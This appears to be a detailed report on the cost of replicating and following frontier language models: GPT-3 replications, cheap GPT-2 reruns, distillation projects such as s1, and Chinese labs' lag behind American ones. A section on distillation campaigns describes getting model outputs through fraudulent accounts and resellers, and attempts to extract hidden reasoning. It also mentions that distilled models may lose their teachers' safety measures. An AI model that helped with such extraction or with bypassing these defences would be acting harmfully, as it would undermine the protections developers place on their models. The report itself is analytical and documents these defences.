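| HyperClova | Naver, a South Korean internet company | May 2021 |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up | August 2021 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, a Chinese technology company | October 2021 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, with a state-sponsored laboratory | December 2021 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 |
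| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University, with computing from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | August 2022 |

Announcement dates are a poor guide to how long labs took to match GPT-3. DeepMind finished training Gopher, which was better than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not announce it for another year. Judging by announcements would put DeepMind's lag at 19 months. Even so, seven months is too short an estimate for a newcomer, because DeepMind was already scaling up its language models when GPT-3 appeared.

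Only two teams explicitly tried to replicate GPT-3. Meta took 23 months to publish its replication. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, got as far as GPT-NeoX-20B, which used about a sixth as much computing as GPT-3 and performed clearly worse.

Even Meta's success is open to dispute. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) reported that their model roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 14 standard language tests and did worse on three. Its average accuracy was about 2% lower, which only just met the Rethink Priorities definition of a replication. People who used both models complained that OPT was much worse in practice, and the Rethink Priorities researcher later accepted that he probably should not have counted it as a replication. By a strict standard, then, nobody had replicated GPT-3 after two years, although several companies had built something as good or better.

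### Money, skill and help

The study's estimates for the original and the copy are below, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing for the project | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project length | 92 days | 78 days |

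Much of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run came from hardware. Meta used Nvidia's A100 chips, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100s that OpenAI used. The second row is much less certain than the first because it depends on the assumption that a project uses two to five times the computing of its final run, a range based on one expert's opinion and the author's intuition.

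Rethink Priorities put staff costs at $1.7 million for an average project of this kind and the raw training text at $660,000. Computing cost about 16 times as much as staff in total, and 31 times as much as the text. The staff estimate covers only salaries for a small team over a few months. Cottier and colleagues later found that staff made up a much larger share of costs, but they counted far more contributors and included equity.

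Low salary costs do not mean that skill was easy to get. The study ranked expertise as the second-biggest obstacle, after access to computing, and treated the two as partly interchangeable:

FLOP in the final run = (budget ÷ price per FLOP) × utilisation ÷ (overhead × price factor)

The price per FLOP is the on-demand cloud price of a chip running at full speed, divided by the FLOP it performs. The overhead is the project's total compute divided by the final run's compute, and the price factor is the share of the on-demand price that the team pays. At 2022 prices, GPT-3's 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP would have cost about $0.8 million on A100s at full speed with no experiments. The table shows three ways to reach that number of FLOP.

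| Computing budget | Utilisation | Overhead | Price factor | Who could manage it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50% | 2 | 0.3 | Only the leading laboratories |
| $3 million | 40% | 4 | 0.35 | A start-up with $10 million and four engineers experienced with large models |
| $10 million | 30% | 5 | 0.63 | Four people with two years' experience between them |

On these assumptions, skill and good hardware cut computing cost by a factor of ten. The model is crude, and its author gave it 70% confidence, but it shows why a single price for "replicating GPT-3" would have misled anyone in 2022. A small, inexperienced team needed a much larger budget than Meta did and was much less likely to have one.

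DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data, but they did not know that a model of this size would be so useful until they saw GPT-3. The study therefore ranked publicity about GPT-3 as the most important factor in speeding up followers, ahead of sponsored computing and free software. It estimated that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have needed about six months to make the same discovery, with a range of 1 to 18 months.

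Smaller teams depended on donated computing time. The cloud company CoreWeave let EleutherAI use its chips for free, partly to test its hardware, according to Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion*. French research agencies gave BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOM, €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer. Both projects and Meta used Megatron-LM, Nvidia's free code for spreading a large model over many chips.

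By the study's estimate, disclosing all the settings saved a later project only about 8% of the total computing cost. Published settings shortened EleutherAI's work by about a month, but the lack of open training code added two months and the lack of a ready-made dataset added four weeks. The missing code delayed Meta by only about two weeks.

### Failures in the OPT logbook

Meta released the 114-page diary that its engineers kept while training OPT. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of university course notes based on the diary, describes a team with 1,024 chips and three months to use them. A bug in the code that split the model across chips wasted some of the early tuning runs. Trials on a smaller model exposed serious problems in the dataset. The team then launched a full-scale run, saw from live measurements that it was going wrong, and abandoned it for new settings.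 The engineers had no time for a thorough search and stayed close to settings that other developers had published.

The run they kept also went badly. Hardware faults forced at least 35 manual restarts and, by Zhang and colleagues' estimate, more than 70 automatic ones, and the team replaced over 100 servers in two months. When the model's error rate suddenly shot up, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy and continued training with smaller adjustments to the model, repeating work they had already paid for. They also tried a different training algorithm partway through, but progress stalled and they switched back.

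The logbook recorded the cost of idle machines as $2,500 an hour, which is enough to estimate what the interruptions cost. *OPT-175B*, a technical note on the run, counts 63 days from start to finish, and one of the developers described 56 of them as training. At the speed the chips reached, the computation needed about 33 days, so the cluster did useful work only 52–59% of the time. The usual figure for the final run, $1.98 million, covers just those 33 days. If Meta paid for the whole cluster throughout, the bill was $3.4–3.8 million. Three months of the full allocation comes to about $5.5 million, close to the $6 million that Rethink Priorities reached by a different method.

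The twofold overhead that OPT's developers estimated was in carbon emissions. In money it was probably larger, since an idle chip uses less electricity but costs the same to rent. OPT's overhead may also have been low by Meta's own standards. Meta AI wrote in its announcement, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, that experimentation can sometimes take ten times the resources of the final run.

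### BLOOM and OLMo

BigScience tracked the energy used by the whole BLOOM project. The final training run used 433 megawatt-hours, 37% of the total, according to *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model. The project therefore used 2.7 times as much energy as the final run, a larger overhead than Zhang and colleagues estimated for OPT.

Even the final run's footprint depends on what is included. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) put the final run's emissions at 24.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide when counting only the power used for computation, and at 50.5 tonnes when idle equipment and hardware manufacture were included. This gap resembles the one between the price of a run and the price of the cluster. A comparable study of an Arabic model, *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*, attributed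 more than half of the project's emissions to pre-training and 35% to other research, storage and staff.

The most detailed measurements come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle that publishes the data and code for its OLMo models as well as the weights. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, start from a simple formula for the cost of a result:

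cost ∝ E × D × H

Developers usually report the cost of processing one training example (E) multiplied by the number of examples (D), and leave out the number of experiments (H). Morrison and colleagues measured all three for a series of models with up to 13 billion active parameters.

The project's 813 development runs took 680,000 of its 1.65 million chip-hours, or 41%. Development used about 70% as much chip time as the final runs but produced only about 50% as much in emissions, and the paper does not explain the difference. The whole project therefore took 1.5 to 1.7 times the resources of its final runs, depending on the measure.

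The average development run used only about 840 chip-hours, or a little over four days on one eight-chip server. At the autumn 2026 H100 price of $2.75 per hour, all 1.65 million chip-hours would cost about $4.5 million, including $1.9 million for development.

For Olmo 3, released in November 2025, the institute reported that training the largest reasoning model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, one pass through training cost $2.75 million. If the development share was the same as for the earlier models, the total would be $4.1–4.7 million, though a reasoning model probably needs more experiments than those did.

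### GPT-2 for the price of a meal

GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, and reproducing it has become a hobby project. The best-known figures come from the public code of Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. His first project to reach the full model, llm.c, used GPT-2's original design. His later project, nanochat, uses newer designs and only needs to match GPT-2's score on CORE, a set of 22 language tests.

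| Date | Project | Chips and time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | 32 Google TPUs, 168 hours | about $43,000 |
| July 2024 | llm.c | 8 H100s, 24 hours | $672 |
| January 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100s, 3 hours | $73 |
| March 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100s, 1.8 hours | about $43 |

The first figure is Karpathy's estimate from the TPU prices of the time, and the last multiplies the running time by nanochat's January price of $24 an hour for the server. Over seven years the cost fell a thousandfold. Better chips explain part of that, but the last three rows all use the same chip, and the chip time still fell from 192 hours in July 2024 to about 14 in March 2026. All of that reduction came from changes in software, model design and data, and from nanochat no longer having to copy GPT-2's design.

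Those changes were mostly free to Karpathy. His text came from public collections that other organisations had already filtered, and switching to a newer one from Nvidia cut the running time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. An AI agent then found changes that cut it to 1.8 hours, after trying roughly 700 on a smaller model over about two days. The search cost about $1,150 if the agent had an eight-chip server to itself, and it saved $5 per run. The $43 figure excludes the search, just as DeepSeek's $5.6 million excludes its earlier research. But because Karpathy publishes his code, others can use the improvement without paying for the search.

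The price fell this far for matching GPT-2, a target that has not changed since 2019. Researchers know GPT-2's exact score, so they can test a change in an afternoon and see whether it helped. Soon after GPT-2 came out, a Brown University student who replicated it said the task was easy enough for a high-school student with Nvidia's code and enough money. But GPT-2 is far too weak for most of the uses that make people worry about who has a model.

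### Why the overhead is so low

The projects that copied or followed known models spent much less on experiments, relative to their final runs, than companies that develop new ones.

| Project | All computing ÷ final runs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 1.5 | Hours of computing |
| OLMo, up to 13 billion parameters | 1.5–1.7 | Emissions and chip-hours |
| OPT-175B | about 2 | Developers' estimate of emissions |
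| BLOOM | 2.7 | Energy |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | about 4.4 | Money, estimated |
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 10 | Money, estimated |

Part of the gap arises because replication projects report the computing for one model or model family, while the ratios for MiniMax and OpenAI cover all of each company's research. If Meta had compared the cost of all its AI research in 2021 with the cost of OPT's final run, its ratio would have been many times higher.

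The teams that followed OpenAI also had less to find out. OpenAI had already discovered that a model a hundred times the size of its predecessor was worth training, so Meta could assume it. A team that knows roughly what score to expect can also tell early that a run has gone wrong, as Meta's engineers did. EleutherAI had recent practice too, because it had trained smaller models of the same kind before GPT-NeoX. One of GPT-NeoX's main contributors thought the team had also been a bit lucky to need so little testing.

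That practice took resources, as did the other inputs from outside the project. Nvidia paid to write Megatron-LM, OpenAI paid for the experiments behind GPT-3's settings, and EleutherAI gained its experience through earlier projects. A ratio of 1.5 is accurate for what the project used while it was running, but a team starting without those inputs would need more.

Lower ambition also kept the overhead down, but it left OPT with an inefficient design. Meta's team copied GPT-3's recipe because it lacked the budget to look for a better one. In March 2022, while OPT was awaiting release, DeepMind published new scaling results which implied that GPT-3 had too many parameters for the amount of text it had learned from. Rethink Priorities calculated that a model with 15 billion parameters and more text could match GPT-3 with a third of the computing. The smaller model's final run would have cost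 about $1 million at full cloud prices, so Meta could have recovered the cost of a larger experiment budget through a cheaper final run. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that many models of this generation might be under-trained.

The low ratios therefore apply to a follower that tries to replicate a well-documented model and accepts a rough match. Such models have become rarer at the frontier. OpenAI published GPT-3's settings but not GPT-4's, and in 2022 Rethink Priorities estimated a 70% chance that the leading developers would publish less than before. Followers now rely more on reports from developers such as DeepSeek, whose models were behind the best American ones at release.

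## Models trained for under $1,000: distillation and open weights

Karpathy's $43 run matched a model from 2019. In early 2025, two university teams reported matching o1-preview, a reasoning model OpenAI had released a few months earlier, one for $450 and the other for less than $50. Each team fine-tuned an already trained open-weight model on worked answers that another model had written. In this method, called distillation, the model that writes the answers is the teacher and the model that learns from them is the student.

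### s1 and Sky-T1

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) built the cheaper model, s1, from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. They collected 59,029 questions, more than half of them mathematics problems from websites, and sent each one to Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They kept both the chain of reasoning and the answer that Google's interface returned.

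They then cut the collection to 1,000 examples. After removing faulty records, they had two Qwen models attempt each remaining question and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet mark the attempts. They threw out every question that either Qwen model answered correctly. Claude sorted the rest by subject, and the team sampled from 50 subjects, favouring questions with long chains of reasoning.

The final run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours. Muennighoff told TechCrunch that he could rent that much computing for about $20, as Bailey (2025) noted in *Researchers Created an Open Rival to OpenAI’s o1 ‘Reasoning’ Model*. At the autumn 2026 price of $2.75 per chip-hour, the run would cost $19.

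NovaSky, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, trained Sky-T1 from the same base model on 17,000 examples from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model by Alibaba. According to NovaSky's *Sky-T1-32B-Preview*, training took 19 hours on eight H100s. That is 152 chip-hours, or $418 at $2.75 per chip-hour, so the $450 in the title of the team's announcement is also a rental price for the final run.

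The scores below are percentages from Muennighoff and colleagues. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions.

| Model | Distilled examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (the base) | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
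| s1 | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| R1 distilled into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-preview | – | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| o1 | – | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |

The AIME column drew the attention, but it is the weakest evidence. The test has only 30 questions, so s1's lead over o1-preview amounts to fewer than four of them. Two of s1's 17 correct answers also depended on researchers inserting the word "Wait" during testing whenever the model was about to stop reasoning. This made it continue and sometimes correct itself, but it takes more computing for each question. The base model's score also varied between teams, from 26.7% in the s1 tests to 16.7% in NovaSky's.

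Gizmodo's *New AI Reasoning Model Rivaling OpenAI Trained on Less Than $50* called s1 a direct competitor to o1, which is too generous. o1 scored higher on all three tests, and by almost 18 points on the science questions. Still, 26 minutes of training doubled the base model's AIME score and added 9 to 11 points on the other two tests, which is a large effect for $19.

### Who paid for s1

The $19 pays for one of the inputs to s1. The ledger below lists the others.

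| Input | Who paid | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | Alibaba | about $7 million in chip time, on the assumption explained below |
| Questions | Competition organisers, compilers of public collections, Stanford examiners | 59,029 questions from 16 sources |
| Training the teacher | Google | not public |
| Using the teacher | The s1 team or its sponsors | 59,029 requests |
| Marking and sorting | Anthropic trained Claude; the s1 team or its sponsors paid to use it | more than 100,000 requests |
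| Chips for the final run | Stanford, which funded a cluster the team used | 7 chip-hours, $19 |
| Trial run on all 59,000 examples | The same | 394 chip-hours, about $1,080 |
| Staff | Stanford, the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and others | ten authors |

The estimate for the base model assumes that Alibaba trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for V3. The six-FLOP rule then gives 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 2.7 million H100-hours at 30% utilisation. On that assumption, Alibaba used about 380,000 times as many chip-hours to train the base model as s1 used in its final run.

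The s1 team's own experiments also cost far more than the final run. Training on the full collection took 56 times as much chip time and gave no reliable improvement, while training on 1,000 randomly picked examples gave a clearly worse model on AIME (36.7%, against 50.0% for the selected examples under the same conditions). The run could be so short because the examples were carefully selected, and the $19 excludes the cost of selecting them. The requests to Gemini alone probably cost more than that at normal prices. If the answers averaged 4,000 tokens, they would have cost more than $19 at any price above 8 cents per million tokens.

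NovaSky had similar help. The cloud companies Lambda Labs and Anyscale supplied its computing power, and NovaSky's *Sky-T1* (2025) thanks a member of Alibaba's Qwen team for advice.

### How distillation works and what it passes on

A developer that distils a model goes through these steps:

1. It chooses a student that already handles language and the subject fairly well.
2. It writes or collects questions that call for the skill it wants.
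3. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with the reasoning if the teacher reveals it.
4. It discards faulty, easy or repetitive examples.
5. It trains the student to predict the teacher's text one token at a time.

The fifth step lowers a loss, as in pre-training:

loss = −Σ log p(token | question and all earlier tokens)

Here p is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. Each adjustment makes the student a little more likely to produce the teacher's wording, so it learns to set out a problem, check its work and backtrack as the teacher does. A teacher can also write practice problems for reinforcement learning or grade the student's attempts.

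Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that 1,000 examples were enough because the base model's pre-training had already included a lot of reasoning, and fine-tuning only activated the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which builds on the same experiments, treats this as established. The quality of the examples supports this explanation. Claude judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 answers correct, so s1 can hardly have improved by memorising right answers, and it more likely learned how to work through problems. If the explanation is right, most of s1's ability came from the base model that Alibaba's $7 million paid for, and the same 1,000 examples would do much less for a weaker base.

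Facts are harder to pass on. The student distilled from R1 with 800,000 examples trailed its teacher by 3 points on MATH500, 7 on AIME and 9 on GPQA, which depends most on knowledge. Part of that gap must come from size, since R1 has about twenty times as many parameters. Sky-T1, which is the same size as its teacher, came within 7 points of it on AIME and beat it by 4 on GPQA. Longer reasoning doesn't fill the gap either, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), which covers 14 reasoning models, including students of R1 that the researchers kept going by adding "Wait" up to 12 times.

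All these tests use short questions with checkable answers, so they are weak evidence of how well a distilled model would handle a week of software work. A student model learns its teacher's refusals only if the student's developer collects them, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body for frontier developers, warns that copied capabilities may arrive without the matching safety measures. The student's developer also doesn't acquire the teacher's training methods, so it can't use them to build a better model.

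### The campaigns against Claude

The s1 team put about 59,000 questions to Gemini. The Verge's *Researchers trained an OpenAI rival in half an hour* (2025) pointed out that Google's terms forbid customers to use the service to develop competing models, but an academic project that published everything caused little concern. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) later accused three Chinese companies of working on a much larger scale, collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

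Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the companies had gained access through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. It said MiniMax targeted coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic holds most of the evidence for these accusations. It matched internet addresses, payment details and timing to particular laboratories, and said that industry partners had seen the same behaviour. It also had an interest in the conclusion, because it used the post to argue for export controls on chips. Its count may include ordinary use. In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, backed the charge against MiniMax in a joint advisory and named five other companies. However, they added that MiniMax's engineers had also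 used Claude to write the company's own software.

Anthropic's February post includes no response from the accused companies. DeepSeek's researchers had denied a related charge five months earlier, saying that R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' output, according to Scientific American.

The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the cost of data that the company distilled from American models. The figure would omit the cost of any such data, but the agencies' list of source models is poor evidence that DeepSeek used much of it. At least eight of the twelve models they name, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after DeepSeek released both V3 and R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions.

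Later accusations were larger. In June 2026 Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. By September it put the number at more than 151 million between May and July, according to the radio station WDEZ. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its replies. OpenAI reported a campaign against its models that began in July and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, though CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence.

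### What the exchanges would cost

Anthropic has not said how long the exchanges were, so estimating their price requires guessing their length. The table uses the 2025 public prices of Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

| Assumed length of an exchange | Price each | MiniMax, 13 million | Alibaba, 151 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | 1.8 cents | $0.2 million | $2.7 million |
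| 5,000 in, 2,000 out | 4.5 cents | $0.6 million | $6.8 million |
| 30,000 in, 3,000 out | 13.5 cents | $1.8 million | $20 million |

The middle row is a reasonable central guess for MiniMax, though coding work often involves long inputs. Anthropic's larger Opus models cost up to five times as much in 2025, so the most expensive case is about $9 million. The companies probably paid less than the public price. Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that Chinese users buy access to Claude on a grey market at 70–90% below the public price, partly because resellers share subscriptions among customers and sell the logs to model developers. At that discount, the middle row comes to $60,000–180,000 for MiniMax.

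Training on the data is also cheap. At the middle length, 13 million exchanges contain 91 billion tokens. Training a network of V3's size on them for one pass would cost about $52,000 at $2.75 per chip-hour and 30% utilisation.

Even the $9 million case is only about 6% of the $142 million MiniMax spent on research compute in the first nine months of 2025. The purchase gave MiniMax the product of Anthropic's research, on which Anthropic probably spent around $4 billion in computing in 2025 alone. But it did not replace MiniMax's own research, on which MiniMax spent even more in 2026. A developer that distils from a leader gets good training examples in the areas it asks about, but it still has to build and test the student model.

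### Attempts to cut off the supply

Leading developers have responded to distillation mainly by hiding their models' reasoning and closing accounts. OpenAI now shows customers only a summary of the reasoning. To test the effect, it trained copies of one student model on either the exact reasoning or summaries with final answers. The copies trained on exact reasoning did better on cybersecurity tests, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). The same article reports that OpenAI closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts in a week and wants Congress to legislate.

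Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that its new methods cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that, on OpenAI's internal test, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies measured their own defences against methods they knew about, and the figures exclude distillers who escape detection. O'Shei also objects that paying customers need the reasoning to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

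Governments have done less. In April 2026 the White House promised to share information, help develop best practices and explore ways of holding foreign companies accountable. According to Uren, it was about to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist in June, but held back to avoid a dispute with Beijing. The agencies' September advisory recommends that American developers share intelligence and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. In July, Uren expected the grey market to adapt to anything short of an outright ban, because it serves many paying users besides AI companies. The new defences came later, and they apply to every buyer because they change what the model reveals.

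### Three routes to a capability

A developer that wants a capability can train a model from scratch, adapt an open-weight model or distil a closed one. The cost of a training run applies to the first route, though it covers only part of the expense. Training from scratch also leaves the developer with a team that can build the next model.

When a model's weights are open, the number of organisations using it has almost no effect on total training costs. If n organisations each train a model that costs C, they spend n × C in total. If one developer publishes its weights and n organisations each spend a on adapting them, the total is C + n × a. The final training runs for V3 and R1 together cost $5.9 million in chip time. A thousand organisations that repeated both runs would spend $5.9 billion. A thousand that download R1 add nothing to DeepSeek's $5.9 million, or about $19,000 in total if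 each also does a fine-tuning run the size of s1's. They do need hardware to run the model. A single H100 is enough for a model the size of s1, but R1 needs a large server.

Forecasters therefore cannot use the spread of such a capability to estimate the training budgets of those who have it. R1 was the most popular open-weight model on the sharing platform Hugging Face when DeepSeek published its costs. According to CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, a Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system that runs on DeepSeek's models. Neither the unit nor the company needed to be able to train such a model.

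Distilling a closed model costs each user more than using open weights, because each distiller must pay for its own exchanges with the model and needs a student to train. But if a company distils a closed model and publishes the student's weights, everyone gets whatever the student learned from the teacher for free. Anthropic stressed this danger in February.

Distillation and open weights both depend on someone else's decisions. A leading developer can hide its model's reasoning, refuse customers or keep its best model to itself, and a publisher can stop releasing weights. Users can often switch suppliers. The s1 team, for example, later replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's, and the resulting model, s1.1, did better. DeepSeek can't withdraw R1 from people who have already downloaded it, but that model stays at the level of January 2025. If publishers stopped releasing weights and leading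 developers managed to prevent distillation, organisations that had relied on either route would keep their existing models but fall further behind the frontier each month, unless they could pay for their own training.

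## Chinese labs in 2025 and 2026: who kept pace and at what cost

In 2025 and 2026, five or six Chinese developers stayed roughly two to eight months behind the American leaders, depending on who measured it, and staying that close took much more money than any published training run cost. This fits Amodei's forecast better than that of many commentators, who, when DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure became famous in January 2025, expected small budgets to carry many developers to the frontier. Amodei predicted that several companies would soon match V3 cheaply and then spend far more on stronger models.

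### How many came close

The number of Chinese companies training language models fell after 2023, when there were so many that people spoke of a "hundred-model war". A cover story on Global Neighbours describes a shakeout that left a handful of leading start-ups, including DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

Four Chinese developers reached about the level of OpenAI's GPT-5 in April 2026, about eight months after its release in August 2025. GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, a preview of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max 150.2 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 149.9, according to Epoch AI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that the fourth model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well as GPT-5. GPT-5.5 had scored 158 by that April.

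The phone maker Xiaomi joined them later in the year. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists Xiaomi's MiMo among the models that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook in October. With MiniMax there are six, and none is the kind of small laboratory that people imagined in January 2025. Xiaomi and Alibaba are very large companies, Z.ai and MiniMax are publicly listed, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have raised money from China's largest technology firms. The group at the very top is smaller. Interconnects counts four substantial providers of closed models, compared with a much more crowded market for open-weight ones.

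### How to measure a lag

The simplest method follows one score over time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. For each open-weight model, he counted the days between the public release of the first proprietary model to score at least as high and the publication of the open-weight model's weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. It scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier.

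By 3 December nobody had published a better open-weight model, so the gap had grown to 93 days. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day and drops when a follower releases a better model. If L is the lag at release and T is the time between a follower's releases, the lag runs from L up to L + T and averages about L + T/2. The lag at release therefore understates a follower's average lag, especially for one that rarely releases models.

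CAISI starts from individual tasks instead of a ready-made index. It borrows a method from school testing, in which models are the students and test tasks the questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, using 16 sets of tests and 35 models, and gives equal weight to five subjects: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then finds when the best American model had the same ability as the model being evaluated. On its scale, a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4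 solves half the time.

SemiAnalysis asked how long open-weight models took to catch up with the model that opened each period of AI development. For the current period, which began with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compared models on four tests of long tasks such as software work and web research.

| Measure | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|
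| Raschka | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 71 days |
| Raschka | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 130 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 175 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Kimi K2.6, against Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 months |
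| Cloutier and colleagues | GLM-5.2, against GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |

Epoch AI had earlier estimated the average gap at three months, so by its measure the gap widened slightly. Ergo is the best American open-weight model. Amazon can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford, yet by Raschka's measure it is about three months behind Moonshot.

### Why the measures disagree

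Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing any results, found a lag of eight months. V4 came close to GPT-5.5 on public tests of mathematics and science, scoring 90% on GPQA Diamond, for example, to GPT-5.5's 96%. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

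Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, also ranked lower in outside tests than in Z.ai's own comparison. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, then six months old, and Cloutier and colleagues reached the same result with different tests. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 sets of tests and found open-weight models 4–6 months behind on the public ones and 8–10 months behind on the private ones.

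Developers can train on tasks that closely resemble a public test, which raises a model's score more than its general ability. Closed developers can do this too, but followers gain more from it when buyers and journalists judge them by how close they are to the leader. The private tests give forecasters a better idea of whether a capability has spread, and on those tests followers lag by more than half a year.

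The gap also depends on the skill. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was 6–7 months behind. British and American government testers found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cybersecurity tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026), although it was only three months behind by Raschka's general measure.

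Even a single index can't precisely measure how far a model lags the frontier. Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159 points. GPT-5 had passed the lower figure eight months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro passed the upper one three days after Kimi K2.6 came out. Errors in different models' scores probably move together, so the gap between models is less uncertain than this range implies, but differences of a month or two between measures of the lag mean little.

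The time to catch up also depends on what counts as catching up. Raschka's figure of 130 days for R1 starts from 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues found that R1 was still 12 points short on their own tests, and that DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. They also concluded that the time to catch up has halved with each period, but that trend is based on only three periods and depends on which model they chose as the first in each.

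All these measures count from the day a model goes on sale, but its developer has it earlier. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic finished Mythos, the model behind Fable 5, 114 days before Fable 5's release. Ergo matched Fable 5 on 1 December, 175 days after that release and, by their estimate, 289 days after Anthropic finished Mythos. Followers also delay releasing their models, though probably for less time.

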